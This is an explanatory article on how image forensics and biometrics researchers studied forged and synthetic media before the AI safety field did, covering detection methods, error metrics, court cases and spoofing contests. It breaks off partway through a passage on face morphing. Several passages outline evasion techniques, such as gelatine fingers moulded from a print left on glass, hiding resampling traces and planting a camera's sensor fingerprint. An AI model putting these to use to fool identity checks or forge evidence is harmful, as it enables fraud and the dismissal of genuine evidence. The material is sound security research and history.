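# How biometrics and media forensics researchers framed synthetic media risk before the AI safety field did

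## Synthetic media and the fields that study it

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that a machine has wholly or partly generated. Examples include a portrait of someone who never existed, a cloned voice reading a script, and a film clip in which software has swapped one face for another. Manipulated media is a wider class that includes all synthetic media as well as anything people alter by hand or with ordinary editing software, such as a photograph with an extra figure pasted in. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word dates from late 2017, when members of a Reddit forum began sharing videos that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers.

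Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media, and synthetic media is one kind of manipulated media. In 2019 a video circulated in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed drunk or confused because someone had slowed the footage down. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a survey of detection methods, uses the term "cheap fakes" for manipulations like this one, which need no sophisticated AI. The video was not a deepfake because none of it was machine-generated, but it misrepresented a real person just as a deepfake does.

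Governments use different definitions. The definition of "deep fake" in the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers objects, places and events as well as persons, so long as the content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The subject must also be an "existing" one, but in its July guidelines the European Commission (2026) interpreted this to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic portrait of an invented person can thus be a deep fake in EU law, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, but a dragon or an elephant driving a car cannot. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) had identified pitfalls in the Act's transparency duties before those guidelines came out. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a still broader term. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic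 Content* (2024) applies "synthetic content" to information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", which, read literally, would include the slowed Pelosi video. Any count of deepfakes, and any claim about who foresaw them, depends on which definition is used.

### Three older communities

Media forensics researchers examine whether a file is authentic. *Multimedia Forensics Is Not Computer Forensics* (Böhme, Freiling and colleagues, 2009) tried to define the young field. A sensor, such as a camera or a microphone, turns reality into data, and a court can depend on the data only if they are reliable and authentic. Some forensic researchers look for traces of manipulation, while others try to identify the device that made the recording. They usually have no original for comparison. They also don't assess what the content means, so a genuine photograph with a false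 caption would pass as authentic.

Böhme and colleagues also argued that forging a photograph is harder, in one respect, than removing evidence from a computer. A hard disk has a finite number of states, and a skilled criminal can leave it in one that shows no trace of the crime. Nobody fully knows the reality that a camera recorded, so a forger can never be certain that an altered picture is consistent with it. This argument depends on the image having come from a camera sensor. When a program generates the whole image, an examiner must look for traces of the generator, or notice that the usual traces of a camera are missing.

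Biometrics is the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint, voice or other bodily traits. When a person enrols, the system stores a template of the trait. To check whether someone is an enrolled person, it later compares a fresh capture with that template (verification) or searches a whole database for a match (identification). *Biometrics 101*, a report from IBM's research centre by Bolle, Connell and colleagues, presented greater security as the main advantage over passwords and identity documents, meaning a higher probability that the person at the sensor is the one who enrolled. A match shows only that two measurements are similar, and biometrics researchers recognised this early. By 2000 they were listing circumvention, meaning how easily fraud can fool a system, among the properties by which to judge a trait.

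Speech security researchers ask whether a voice comes from a live person. Suppose a thief secretly records a bank's customer and plays the recording over the phone to the bank's voice check. The recording is unedited, so a forensic examiner looking for manipulation finds none. The voice is the customer's, so the biometric comparison succeeds. Only a test for live speech stops the thief. Synthetic speech makes the problem worse because the thief no longer needs a recording of the customer saying the right words.

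Two US agencies recur in this history. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside teams to do research for the Department of Defense, funded some of the work, and Verdoliva credits its Media Forensics program with important methods and reference datasets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, matters mostly for its testing. In a typical NIST evaluation, developers submit their programs, or their programs' answers, and NIST scores them. A test is called sequestered when the developers never see the test data and someone else runs the evaluation. Sequestered tests give much better evidence than a developer's own figures, because nobody can tune a program to data they have not seen.

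### AI safety and AI ethics

The AI safety field consists of the researchers and organisations whose declared aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether by accident, loss of control or misuse. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much broader definition, the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They think the field should adopt this definition, partly because people would then judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. But they also give evidence that the field's members tend to talk about catastrophic risks from future systems, and often treat research on misinformation, bias or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

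Under the Safety Conception, a laboratory that builds a deepfake detector is already doing AI safety, so it makes no sense to ask whether it got there before AI safety did. Defining the field by its declared aim instead leaves two groups whose documents can be compared. But a field that regards misinformation as marginal will probably come late to forged video, and its lateness may then reflect a choice of subject more than a failure of foresight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the early technical agenda, describes five problems, all of which concern systems that behave badly rather than people who forge things. The slowed Pelosi video shows the same difference in scope. It clearly belongs to media forensics, which studies whether files are authentic, but it falls outside AI safety on either definition because no AI system did the harm.

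The age of the AI safety field is also disputed. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the substantial formalisation of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, while acknowledging older roots. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community behind AI safety, with its interest in effective altruism and existential risk, to the early 2000s. Verdoliva wrote in 2020 that multimedia forensics was at least 15 years old. AI safety and multimedia forensics are therefore close in age if counted from their earliest beginnings, and a field's founding date is weak evidence of when its members took up a particular danger.

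AI ethics researchers start from harms that deployed systems already cause, above all to people with little power, and work on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety researchers have focused more on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

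AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors from the same camp. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model rate how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. This label doesn't necessarily indicate hostility, since a paper can receive it by keeping to its own topic and never mentioning the other field. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational.

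The twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's study cover machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. None is devoted to image forensics, biometrics or speech security. Their map shows a gap between the newer fields of AI safety and AI ethics, but it omits these older communities.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what the defender is protecting. Security researchers write one because no defence works against every attacker. In machine learning, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, it covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

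In one example from Verdoliva's survey, a skilled attacker has altered a file's metadata (the record of camera, date and settings that travels with a picture) to make it useless, and nobody has put a protective mark in the file beforehand. The attacker may want to sway an election, commit fraud or blackmail someone, and the defence has to protect other people's ability to tell that the file is false. The examiner therefore has only the pixels to work with. If a careless forger had left the metadata alone, it might reveal the forgery at once. But social networks routinely strip metadata from uploaded files, so the examiner may have only the pixels even when the forger is unskilled.

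NIST distinguishes fake voices that fool a biometric system from fake voices that mislead a person into helping with a fraudulent payment. A criminal may use the same cloning software for both, but the two attacks need different defences. A liveness check at the bank does not protect an accounts clerk who gets a phone call in a clone of the boss's voice.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a program that scores how likely an item is to be fake. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. The detector makes an error when it flags a genuine item (a false alarm) or fails to flag a fake (a missed fake).

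Take ten items, five genuine and five fake, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Items | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Five genuine | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.65 |
| Five fake | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags four of the five fakes, missing the one at 0.30, and wrongly flags the genuine item at 0.65. Raising the threshold to 0.68 removes the false alarm but misses a second fake, the one at 0.60. Lowering it to 0.28 catches every fake but produces two false alarms. No threshold classifies all ten items correctly, because the scores of the fake and genuine items overlap.

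The equal error rate (EER) is a detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes and flags genuine items at the same rate, and a lower EER is better. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector misses one fake in five and flags one genuine item in five, so its EER is 20%.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of genuine items wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random fake scores above a random genuine item. Five fakes and five genuine items make 25 possible pairs. The fake at 0.60 scores below the genuine item at 0.65, and the fake at 0.30 scores below the genuine items at 0.40 and 0.65. The fake scores higher in the other 22 pairs, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

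Both numbers are useful for comparing detectors but are poor guides to using one, because an operator rarely wants the two error rates to be equal. *Introduction to Biometric Recognition* (Jain, 2024) showed a face matcher with its threshold at 0.54, where it wrongly accepts about one comparison in a million. (A high score there means that two faces match, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from a fake detector's.) An equal error rate doesn't show how the matcher performs at such a strict threshold.

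Neither number reflects how common fakes are. If a website receives 1,000 videos, one of them fake, and runs the toy detector with its threshold at 0.50, it will probably catch the fake but will also flag about 200 genuine videos. A moderator who opens a flagged video will nearly always find that it is genuine. An AUC of 0.88 also describes the detector's performance only on the kinds of fake in the test. Generalisation, meaning how well the detector works on fakes made by methods absent from its training data, needs a separate test.

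### What "before AI safety" would require

The claim that biometrics and forensics researchers framed the risk of synthetic media before the AI safety field did could turn out to be false. Checking it requires dated papers, program announcements or test plans from the time, since people who later became known for a subject tend to remember having seen it coming. The AI safety side also requires dated evidence, and the comparison should use the earliest document in which someone from the field describes the danger, rather than the year the field began.

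To count as framing a risk, a document also has to state a threat, making clear who would attack, how, and who or what would suffer. A paper on the statistical traces that resizing leaves in a photograph might be very useful against forgers, but it would not meet this test if it never mentioned forgery. The forgery should be synthetic, too. Researchers who worried about hand-edited photographs were worrying about manipulated media, and whether their concern extended to machine-made fakes has to be shown in each case.

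Testing also matters, because it is easy to predict that fakes will improve. A research community has gone further when it can measure how often its defences fail on items whose origin the testers know, and further still when the test is sequestered or includes fakes that the developers did not train on. A dated document that describes a threat but provides no way to test a defence is a warning. Warnings can be valuable, and an AI safety essay that gives a dated warning deserves the same credit as a forensics paper that does.

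Researchers can describe a threat years before everyone else, build a careful test around it, and still have the wrong attacker in mind.

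## Image forensics before deepfakes

In 2000 Jan Lukáš tested ways to detect doctored photographs on a handful of montages. One montage put an airplane from a snapshot into the clouds of a different snapshot, and another combined photographs of three real people into a portrait of a fictitious person. His *Digital Images Authentication* started from the idea that "no deliberate changes are made absolutely perfectly", so every edit should leave some mark for a program to find.

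Digital image forensics grew out of this idea over the next few years. Lukáš joined Jessica Fridrich's group at the State University of New York at Binghamton, and Hany Farid led another at Dartmouth College. Farid wrote in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* (2009) that the field had emerged over the previous five years, as doctored photographs turned up in newspapers, scientific journals, political campaigns and courtrooms. The expected users were mostly institutions. American City & County's *For Doctored Photos, A New Flavor Of Digital Truth Serum* (2004) listed the police, the military and the press. The US Air Force paid for much of Fridrich's work, and her final report to it, *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods* (2009), cited reconnaissance and intelligence gathering as well as court evidence. The US Department of Justice helped fund Farid's work, according to SpaceDaily.

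Cameras can protect pictures with a watermark, an invisible pattern that tampering disturbs, but Laser Focus World's *Algorithm detects nonwatermarked digital forgeries* explained that most cameras could not add one. Researchers therefore looked for traces that forgers leave by accident. They usually assumed that the forger was altering a genuine photograph in a photo editor and knew nothing about forensics.

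### Copied and resized regions

A forger who wants to hide a truck in an aerial photograph can cover it with grass from elsewhere in the same picture. The patch blends in because it matches its new surroundings in colour and grain. But the picture now contains two almost identical areas of grass, which is rare in real scenes. In 2003, Fridrich, Lukáš and Soukal published a way to find such copies.

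"Detection of Copy-Move Forgery in Digital Images" (2003) describes a program that finds areas copied from one part of a picture to another. The program moves a window of 16 by 16 pixels across the picture, one pixel at a time, and turns each block into a list of rounded numbers that describe its coarse and fine detail. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 970,225 such blocks, and comparing every pair would take about 470 billion comparisons. The program instead sorts the lists, which puts matching blocks next to each other, and records the distance and direction between the blocks in each matching pair. Two patches of blue sky may match by chance, but hundreds of pairs with the same distance and direction almost certainly come from a copy.

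The method assumes that the forger takes the patch from the same picture and pastes it unchanged. A forger can defeat it by taking the grass from another photograph, or by rotating or enlarging the patch until the blocks no longer match.

Rotating or enlarging a picture leaves a different trace. Software that enlarges a picture has to fill in the extra pixels, usually by averaging their neighbours. If a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 40 and 30 grows to seven, the new row is 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 35, 30. The second, fourth and sixth values are averages of the pixels on either side, while the original pixels generally are not. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) used this regularity to detect resampling.

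An examiner doesn't know which pixels the resizing software created or how it weighted their neighbours. Popescu and Farid's program starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the probability that each pixel is a weighted sum of its neighbours. It uses those probabilities to improve the weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. *On the Role of Differentiation for Resampling Detection* (2012) describes the result as a probability map in which resized areas show a repeating pattern. If one person in a group photograph has the pattern and the rest do not, someone has probably resized that person to fit. A pattern across the whole picture is weak evidence of tampering, since people often resize photographs for innocent reasons.

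American City & County reported that Farid's method was "practically infallible" on several hundred good-quality doctored pictures, but less accurate on JPEG files. This was a serious limit because cameras and websites usually used JPEG. Its compression discards fine detail, including the small correlations that the detector relies on. A knowledgeable forger can also remove the traces on purpose. Kirchner and Böhme (2008), in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, added small random shifts to the resizing step, which broke up the repeating pattern while keeping the picture presentable.

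### Matching a photograph to a camera

Lukáš, Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan published their method of identifying a camera from flaws in its sensor in 2006. Each pixel converts light into electrons, and small differences in size and silicon make some pixels slightly more sensitive than others. A pixel that receives light of intensity *Y* registers *Y* + *YK*, where *K* is its small deviation in sensitivity. A pixel with a *K* of 0.01 records 1% too much in every photograph the camera takes. The full set of *K* values serves as the camera's fingerprint.

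To estimate a camera's fingerprint, an examiner takes many photographs with it, subtracts a smoothed version of each to remove most of the scene, and averages what remains. Averaging 120 photographs shrinks the random noise, which differs from shot to shot, by a factor of about 11, while the fingerprint stays. Fridrich averaged 120 evenly lit images from a Canon camera and found a pattern with a variance of 0.5, so a typical pixel deviated by about 0.7 on a scale of 256 brightness levels. The examiner then extracts the noise from the questioned photograph and measures its correlation with the fingerprint. A high correlation links the photograph to that camera. If the fingerprint is present everywhere except around one figure, someone has probably pasted the figure in.

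Sensor fingerprinting, which identifies the camera that took a photograph, had better evidence behind it than any other method of the period. Khanna, Mikkilineni and Delp tested it independently in *Forensic Camera Classification* (2009) and classified close to 100% of images correctly. In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler tested it on more than a million Flickr photographs taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. That was enough cameras to estimate how often the method links a photograph to the wrong one, the error that matters most to a person on trial.

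To estimate a camera's fingerprint, an examiner needs the camera itself or a batch of its photographs. The fingerprint weakens as the image gets darker, so very dark areas carry almost none of it. Overexposed areas carry none at all, and an examiner can't conclude anything from its absence in either. The examiner must also assume that nobody has planted the fingerprint. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen's *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* considers an attacker who estimates the fingerprint of a victim's camera from a set of its photographs and adds it to an incriminating picture. The attacker's estimate also contains leftover noise from those particular photographs. If the victim still has some of them, an examiner can show that their noise matches the incriminating picture's more closely than a shared camera would explain.

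### Lighting and shadows

Farid and his student Micah Johnson developed a method based on how light falls on surfaces. A matte surface looks brightest where it faces the light. An examiner can tell which way the surface faces along an object's outline, such as the edge of a cheek against the background, because there it faces at a right angle to the camera's line of sight. Its brightness at the outline is roughly *A* + *aX* + *bY*, where *a* and *b* are the rightward and upward components of the direction it faces, *X* and *Y* are the strength of the light from the right and from above, and *A* is the background light from all sides.

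Three points on the outline are enough to solve for the three unknowns. If the brightness is 120 where the outline faces right, 160 where it faces up, and 168 at a point in between where *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8, then *A* is 80, *X* is 40 and *Y* is 80. The light therefore comes from the upper right, about 63 degrees above the horizontal. If the same calculation for the next person in the picture puts the light at the upper left, the two probably did not stand together under the same sun. Shadows can be checked in a similar way. With a single small light source, a line from any point of a shadow through the matching point on the object leads back to the light, so all such lines in a genuine photograph meet at one point.

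Lighting checks need no fine pixel detail, so they can still work after compression has hidden the traces of resizing. But the calculation assumes one distant light and matte surfaces of even colour, and it helps little under an overcast sky or several lamps. A forger can also choose source photographs with similar lighting, or build the whole scene in a rendering program, which keeps the lighting consistent automatically. Verdoliva wrote in 2020 that sophisticated manipulations increasingly avoid physical mistakes, and that methods based on pixel traces had become far more common.

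### What the early test sets could measure

Researchers needed collections of forgeries with known answers to compare their methods. The public ones were small.

| Test set | Year | Genuine images | Forged images | Type of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, greyscale | 2004 | 933 | 912 | automatic splices in blocks of 128 by 128 pixels |
| Columbia, colour | from 2004 | 183 | 180 | splices, uncompressed |
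| REWIND, "Realistic" | 2011–2013 | 69 | 69 | edits by hand |
| CASIA v1.0 | 2013 | 800 | 921 | splices |
| CASIA v2.0 | 2013 | 7,491 | 5,123 | splices and other tampering |
| CoMoFoD | 2013 | 260 | 260 | copies within one image |

REWIND, a European Union project, generated 4,800 forgeries automatically. The first IEEE Image Forensics Challenge, an international competition in 2013, was more ambitious. Its organisers collected thousands of indoor and outdoor images from 25 cameras. The forgeries included splices, copied objects and objects removed by filling in the background.

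A detector's false alarm rate is hard to estimate from a small test set. If a detector flags none of REWIND's 69 genuine photographs, its true false alarm rate could still be about 4% (the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of photographs). A newspaper running it on 10,000 genuine photographs could then get anywhere from no false alarms to more than 400.

A real forger may paste in a figure, resize it, blur the seam, compress the file and post it on a social network, and each step can erase the trace of an earlier one. A detector's score on a set with a single kind of forgery, such as Columbia's clean, automatic splices, does not show how well it would detect an image edited this way. Most sets also lacked a record of the edits, so a tester could not work out which step had defeated a detector. DARPA's Media Forensics program later paid professionals to make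 forgeries and log every step. None of the sets in the table included a scene that a computer had generated from scratch, although a defendant in a US court had raised that possibility by 1987.

### Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition

In 1996 Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexual conduct, including images made entirely by computer. Britain and Canada had already changed their laws to cover "pseudo-photographs", as Bouldin recounts in *Criminal Realism*. The US government defended the Act in part by arguing that if computer images became indistinguishable from photographs, people with photographs of real abuse could say that a computer had made them, and prosecutors might be unable to prove otherwise.

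In April 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down the ban on sexually explicit images that only appear to show minors, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The Court had allowed states to ban child pornography in 1982 because making it harms the children in it, and Justice Kennedy reasoned for the majority that an image made without a child does no such harm. The government had argued that computer-made images would make it harder to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that the state may not ban lawful speech as a way of reaching unlawful speech. Kennedy also doubted that the two kinds of image were interchangeable, since few people would risk prison for abusing children if computer images would serve. The ruling left in place a separate provision on pictures altered to show identifiable real children, which nobody had challenged.

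The justices' disagreement over proof was partly about where technology was heading. Justice Thomas agreed with the result because the government could not name any defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that the images were computer-generated, but he left room for a narrower ban if that changed. Justice O'Connor and Chief Justice Rehnquist would have upheld the ban on computer-generated images. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that Rehnquist considered keeping the law enforceable a compelling aim.

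Congress debated a replacement, which the Congressional Research Service analysed in *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child*, and passed the PROTECT Act in 2003. The act narrowed the ban to computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, and let defendants avoid conviction by proving that no actual child was involved. The National District Attorneys Association still warned its members in a newsletter (NDAA) that after *Ashcroft* the government had to prove that a child was real.

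In this threat model, a defendant who possesses a genuine photograph of child abuse claims it is synthetic. The people at risk are the children in the photograph, whose abuse might go unpunished. Legal scholars later coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a liar gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake. Lawyers and forensic researchers were working on this problem 15 years before the word "deepfake" existed.

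### Telling renderings from photographs

Farid reviewed the *Ashcroft* ruling and the available techniques in *Creating and Detecting Doctored and Virtual Images* (2004). A few months later, in *How Realistic is Photorealistic?*, Lyu and Farid (2005) presented what they believed was the first program to separate photographs from photorealistic renderings. They cited the ruling as a reason for the work, and the US Department of Homeland Security provided part of their funding.

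Lyu and Farid's method uses wavelets, which split an image into layers of detail by size and direction. In a photograph, most values in a layer are close to zero, with a few large ones at edges, and a strong edge in one place predicts strong values nearby and in the coarser layers. Lyu and Farid described each layer with four statistics of its values (mean, variance, and two measures of the shape of their distribution) and the same four statistics of the errors in predicting each value from its neighbours. These eight statistics, calculated for three sizes, three directions and three colour channels, give 216 numbers per image, from which a classifier learned to tell the two kinds of image apart.

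The researchers trained their classifier on 80% of a set of 40,000 photographs and 6,000 renderings and tested it on the rest, repeating this in 100 random trials. They reported that the best version recognised 66.8% of the photographs and let 1.2% of the renderings pass as photographs. In a test set of 8,000 photographs and 1,200 renderings, it would correctly label about 5,340 images as photographs and wrongly label only 14 that way. It would also label about 2,660 real photographs as renderings, more than twice the number of true renderings. A prosecutor could make good use of a verdict of "photograph", but most verdicts of "rendering" would be wrong.

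The paper's introduction gives the figures the other way round, with 67% of renderings caught and 1% of photographs misclassified, which would favour the defence instead. The low error rate is doubtful on either reading. When Lyu and Farid tried the classifier on 14 images from a different website, it misjudged two of the seven photographs and two of the seven renderings. The sample is small, but two mistakes in seven would be unlikely at an error rate of about 1%. The classifier may have learned how particular websites processed their files, because all 40,000 photographs came from one website and the renderings from two others. Lyu and Farid retrained it with random labels and its accuracy collapsed, but this check cannot rule out a difference between websites.

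Fridrich's report presented a camera's sensor-noise fingerprint as a sign that an image is not a computer rendering, and one of her group's patent filings gave child pornography cases as an example. But anyone can display a rendering on a screen and photograph it, and the new picture will carry a genuine fingerprint. Researchers at Columbia University knew of this trick by February 2005, when they released *Columbia Photographic Images and Photorealistic Computer Graphics Dataset*. One of its four parts consists of renderings photographed off a screen.

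Lyu and Farid expected their approach to extend to telling synthetic voices and video from natural ones. They also expected opponents to develop countermeasures, which would lead to better detectors.

### Forensic evidence in court

To get a picture admitted in a US court, a lawyer needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the lawyer claims. An expert, however, must satisfy the judge that the method is reliable. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, federal judges have asked whether the method has been tested and what its error rate is. Large trials like the one on Flickr photographs help to answer those questions. Fridrich and Goljan had already helped Scottish police as experts in a child abuse case that depended on whether one camera had taken several images. Fridrich described it as the first use of camera identification in court.

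The claim that incriminating images might be computer-made is older than *Ashcroft*. In *U.S. v. Nolan* (1987), the defendant complained that the prosecution had not ruled out wax figures, composites or computer generation. The appeals court refused to require expert testimony in every case. In *United States v. Marchand* (2004), tried in New Jersey, the defence pointed to Poser, a program for creating images of people, and the government showed the court examples of what Poser could do in response.

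In 2006 a federal judge in Massachusetts took the problem more seriously. In *United States v. Frabizio*, she excluded testimony from a prosecution expert who had judged the images by eye, reasoning that nobody can reliably spot computer generation by looking. She held that the government needed a better expert or other evidence that the children were real. Her order, which Katz Justice quotes, supports the exclusion by citing Lyu and Farid's statement that some renderings are nearly impossible to tell from photographs. They had written it to explain the need for a detector.

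Other courts did not follow her. In *United States v. Rodriguez-Pacheco* (2007), prosecutors had called a pediatrician to testify about the children's ages and an FBI specialist to testify about whether the people were real, but the appeals court's majority kept the *Nolan* rule that jurors may decide whether the people are real from the images alone. A Wisconsin court adopted the same view, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Possession of Child Pornography, § 948.12(1m)* (2008). Investigators could often avoid the question by matching a picture to a known victim. When they could not, prosecutors sometimes called a computer expert to explain how hard such images were to fake, as 6abc's *Digital child photos, problems for prosecution* reported. Farid testified for the prosecution in some cases.

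That argument and the case for relying on jurors' eyes both grow weaker as rendering improves. Reason's *Study of Virtual Images Suggests Jurors May Not Know Child Porn When They See It* described a later study in which Farid and colleagues asked 250 people to judge 60 images of faces. They expected people to manage the task "for a few years to come", after which courts would need better software. Image generators have since produced realistic abuse imagery without a camera, as Congress feared in 1996.

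## Fake fingerprints, masks and merged passport photos

Forensic examiners usually study a picture long after someone made it, but a fingerprint reader on a door must accept or reject a finger in about a second, and the forger may be standing in front of it. Biometrics researchers therefore came to treat a forged finger or face as an attack on a machine, and they measured how often the attack worked.

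### Gelatine fingers

In the early 2000s manufacturers were adding fingerprint readers to PCs and portable devices, but hardly anyone published tests of them against fake fingers. Patents described "live and well" checks, but manufacturers usually didn't reveal whether their products used them. In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) tested fake gelatine fingers on 11 readers.

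When a volunteer cooperated, the researchers pressed the person's finger into soft plastic and filled the dent with gelatine. They also copied fingers without the owner's help by photographing a print left on glass, cleaning up the picture on a computer and etching it into a circuit board, which served as the mould. Gelatine was a good choice because some readers sense the electrical properties of skin. Those readers ignored silicone fingers, but moist gelatine conducts about as well as a real finger.

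All 11 readers enrolled gelatine fingers as if they were live. They then accepted fingers moulded from a volunteer in 68% to 100% of attempts, and fingers made from a print left on glass in at least 67%. Five people supplied fingers for the moulds and one supplied the print on glass, too few to measure how much the success rate varies between people. But the results showed that none of the 11 products had a working defence against fakes made from gelatine, which is sold in supermarkets.

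This threat model is complete. The attacker is a thief who takes a fingerprint from a drinking glass, wants to log in as someone else and needs a few cheap materials. The forgery is made of gelatine, though, so it isn't synthetic media, even if one of the two recipes uses a digital image as an intermediate step.

### Contests and government programmes

In 2009 the University of Cagliari in Italy and Clarkson University in the United States organised the first LivDet contest, short for liveness detection. Entrants trained their programs on images of live and fake fingers, and the organisers tested them on images they had held back. The fakes were made of gelatine, silicone and Play-Doh, and the images came from three optical scanners. Only four teams' programs reached the test. The organisers repeated the contest every two years and made it harder. In 2015 they added fakes to the test made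 of materials absent from the training images. The winner still labelled about 95% of all images correctly, although most programs did worse on the unfamiliar materials.

A sister contest for iris scanners had much worse results in 2020. The organisers supplied no training set and included new kinds of fake eye. The best program wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of real irises but accepted about 59% of the fakes.

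The European Union funded TABULA RASA, a project led by the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland from 2010 to 2014. It studied attacks on systems that recognise people by their faces, voices, irises, fingerprints or way of walking. Its researchers filmed 50 people, then presented a camera with images of them on paper, phones and tablets, producing a public set of 1,300 videos. They also bought wearable masks of 17 people from a company that worked from ordinary photographs. At a conference in Madrid in 2013, they invited attendees to fool their systems, and a woman wearing make-up got a face recogniser to accept her as a man. Speech researchers began a similar series of public tests, ASVspoof, for fake voices.

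The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began its Odin programme in 2017. Odin's teams built sensors and software to detect fake faces, fingers and irises, often using infrared or other light that ordinary cameras don't record. Government testers, with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in a leading role, then tried the detectors on fakes the teams hadn't seen. The programme judged detectors at a setting where they could flag at most one genuine user in 500. An airport or an embassy would need a setting about that strict, because nearly everyone who uses the sensor is honest.

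### The attacker in the standard, and two error rates

These efforts needed a common way to report results. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2017) provided one. It defines a presentation attack as presenting an artefact or human characteristics to a sensor "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". The artefact may be a mask, a gelatine finger or a tablet playing a video. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants to be taken for someone else, or a concealer, such as a person on a watch list who wants to avoid being recognised.

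In the standard, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it wrongly flags. Both rates measure only the detector, so a fake that gets past it must still resemble the victim closely enough to match in the face or fingerprint comparison.

Testers have to calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack. Suppose a laboratory tests a phone's face login and gets these invented results:

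| Type of attack | Attempts | Classified as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Video on a tablet | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All attempts pooled | 500 | 26 | 5.2% |

If the detector also turned away 20 of 1,000 genuine users, its BPCER is 2%. The pooled figure of 5.2% understates the risk, because an attacker who learns that masks work will use a mask and succeed about two times in five. A laboratory can also lower the pooled figure without improving the product. If it tries another 1,000 printed photographs and ten get through, the pooled rate falls to 2.4%, although the phone is as easy to fool as before. The standard therefore uses the rate for the attack type that succeeds most often, so the phone's APCER is 40%.

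A good silicone mask costs far more than a printed photograph, so a bank with small accounts may sensibly ignore masks. The standard allows for this by grouping attacks by the effort and skill they require and finding the worst type within each group. A more serious problem is that testers can only report the worst attack they thought to try.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, adopted the standard for product certification. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) lists the standard as a normative reference, so vendors must follow it to get a certificate. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) applied the same error rates to 82 programs that look for fakes in ordinary photographs and video in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reported that they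 broke the results down by nine types of attack, and that combining several programs worked better than using one.

The performance of liveness detection products varies more when they are tested with real people. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covered a US Department of Homeland Security test of 18 systems, whose performance varied widely. Six were active, meaning that they ask the user to do something such as turn their head, and twelve were passive. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) found that commercial detectors performed significantly worse in low light and when the software took the picture automatically. Laboratory results can therefore overstate how well a product works in a dimly lit home.

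### How two people come to share one passport

A presentation attack at a border requires a convincing mask and somebody else's passport. A face morph is a single photograph blended from two faces so that both people match it, which removes the need for a mask. The fraud takes place at the passport office, months before the flight.

Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, explain the usual method. Software marks corresponding points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and joins them into a mesh of triangles. It shifts the points to positions between the two faces, stretches each photograph to fit and then blends the pixels. For a blend with weight *α* the brightness at each point is

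(1 − *α*) × (brightness in photograph A) + *α* × (brightness in photograph B).

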